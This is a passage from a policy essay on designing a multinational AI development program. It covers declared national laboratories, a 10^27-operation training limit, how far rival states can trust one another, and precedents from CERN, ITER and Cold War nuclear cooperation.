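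As a compromise, Petropoulos and colleagues propose keeping sensitive work at one central facility and sending the rest to partner institutions and computing hubs around Europe. More members would then get jobs and skills from the program. Hosting a hub would not give B custody, however, since low-security research there provides no control over the models at the central facility.

### Declared national projects

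A ban on national projects gives a frightened member a reason to hide one. In the spiral of suspicion described earlier, B secretly built a laboratory as insurance, and A took it for the start of a betrayal. The members could instead allow such laboratories as long as each member declares its own.

A declaration might list the site, the number of chips, the general purpose and any staff who had worked in the shared program. Inspectors would check the chips and the list of names. The laboratory could use the program's results once every member had them, and members would record each transfer so that nobody got an early copy. Very large training runs would still need permission.

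Forethought sets that last limit at 10²⁷ operations. A member that wanted to train a larger model would need the project's approval, and it would have to accept oversight to verify that the model couldn't meaningfully automate AI research. An H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. With 10,000 chips, reaching the limit would take

10²⁷ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds

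or about eight years. With 100,000 chips it would take less than ten months. The limit therefore leaves small national laboratories alone, and the members would need a separate threshold, perhaps based on the number of chips, for what they had to declare. A laboratory that began with stolen weights could also stay far below 10²⁷. Forethought would let the project change the limit as training methods improved.

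Declaration makes a hidden laboratory stronger evidence of bad faith. Suppose, as before, that A sees a 10% chance that B plans to take the program's secrets and leave. When national projects were forbidden, a loyal but frightened B had a 50% chance of building one in secret, so discovering it raised A's suspicion only to 18%. If nine out of ten such laboratories would now be declared, a loyal B has only a 5% chance of hiding one. Discovery then raises A's suspicion to

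0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

assuming that a disloyal B would always hide its laboratory. It might be cleverer to declare a modest one and use it as cover. A lawful laboratory gives B a reason to buy chips, hire engineers and draw a lot of power, and inspectors would find it harder to notice that some of all this was going elsewhere.

The other drawback is that people can openly take know-how home, which is fair only if B's people have seen as many parts of the program as A's. The declarations should probably also leave out how capable each laboratory's models are, to avoid setting off a race.

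### Sharing less

All four devices are meant to make it safe to share something very valuable. A and B could instead share only work that neither would mind the other having.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four dangers of joint research. It might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm. After weighing these dangers in four areas, they judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

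Verification research is well suited to a shared program because it usually confirms a claim someone has already made. A method for proving how much compute a training run used need not make any model better. The main danger is that one partner might build in a backdoor that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This would also give A and B a way to build inspection equipment they both trust.

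Shared protocols mostly contain what both sides know. They could define an AI incident, for instance, since the new channel between the United States and China requires a definition. Rivals could also agree on standards for protecting model weights without describing their own defenses. States could still seek an advantage, because they often push for technical standards that suit their own companies.

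Infrastructure is riskier because a cluster of chips bought for safety research can also train harmful systems, and a partner could tamper with it. But sharing the cluster would make it easier for each side to see what the other was doing. Evaluations are risky because a good test has to draw out everything a model can do, and the techniques for doing this may also improve models in ordinary use. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. Testing for skill at cyberattacks might also reveal a country's own weak points.

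These conclusions rest on researchers' judgment rather than trials, and the researchers didn't try to measure how much good each kind of cooperation would do. Such cooperation does have a Cold War precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

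A limited program would remove most of the ways A could use security rules against B, because there would be no shared weights to guard and few secrets to compartmentalize. But B would not get an advanced AI system for its money. A would also continue to build its own system openly, so B would know that A had a national project instead of only suspecting it.

#### CERN's two rules

CERN is the best-known example of sharing less. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* limits it to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and related work. It may have "no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, so a host has no publication delay to abuse.

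The two rules conflict, however, because armies can read published papers too. CERN's *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* acknowledges that publication alone cannot prohibit military use, but a contract can. CERN therefore licenses some of its technology on terms that forbid military use. Its counterpart in Dubna, north of Moscow, limits the use of its results to peaceful purposes, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025).

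Both rules would be harder to keep in a shared AI program. If the program published its weights, there would be nothing left to steal, but nobody could take the weights back from a terrorist. If it kept them secret and forbade military use, B would have to find out whether A's generals were using the model to plan supply routes, which looks much like planning deliveries for a supermarket. Brundage wants a civilian program but says military use is one of the questions he is least sure about. He even considers letting the program develop defensive military systems and spread them widely.

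Other programs have taken a middle course between publishing results and keeping them secret. The founding treaty of the European organization behind Europa II, the rocket meant to launch Symphonie, limited the organization to peaceful applications and made its results "freely accessible to Member States" (British foreign ministry archive, FCDO 1964). The same rule would have given B's universities the same early access as A's. But results leak sooner when more people can read them.

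The ITER fusion project includes rival powers and delays publication for a reasonable time so that members can protect their inventions. The ITER agreement, as published in the legal database Garant, requires the project's rules on information and intellectual property to be "equal and non-discriminatory for all Members". Under a similar clause, B would still wait six months for the results, but A's companies would not be allowed to read them on the first day.

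### Allies only, or rivals too

The argument for starting with allies is mainly practical. Forethought expects a small group to agree faster, and five of the group's founding countries already have arrangements for sharing secrets. Petropoulos and colleagues would limit full membership to trusted allies so that sensitive technology does not reach competitors. ITER shows the risk of admitting more countries from the start. It is nine years behind schedule despite its pooled resources, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and a similar delay would make an AI program pointless.

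If A is a friendly state, B also loses less by being cheated, so B can stay in the program even when it is more suspicious. Friendship doesn't remove the problem, as Britain discovered in 1942 and again over Galileo.

A program limited to allies leaves out the state its members fear most. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. The program they propose would exclude both countries, so it could make its members less dependent on them but could not slow either one. An American-led program could do more, so it would look more threatening to Beijing. Forethought lists racing or conflict with an excluded China as one drawback of its own plan compared with a project under the United Nations.

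Forethought's proposal invites China to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes the United States would not accept China as one. China could buy shares and vote, but it would have no part of the key and no access to the kill switches. It would still have to stop training the most advanced models outside the project. This would put China in B's position, with fewer protections. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which proposed a similar order of events.

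Brundage thinks the members cannot postpone the question of China for long, given its strength in AI and Taiwan's importance to the chip supply. He hopes both powers might join if the early work on security went well and everyone could see how it was done. His method is much like the small exchanges Jervis suggested. One partner would commit 1% of its computing power, another would match it, and the first would go to 3%. This works for computing power, which a disappointed partner can withdraw the following month, but much less well for training methods, because a partner cannot take back a method it has explained.
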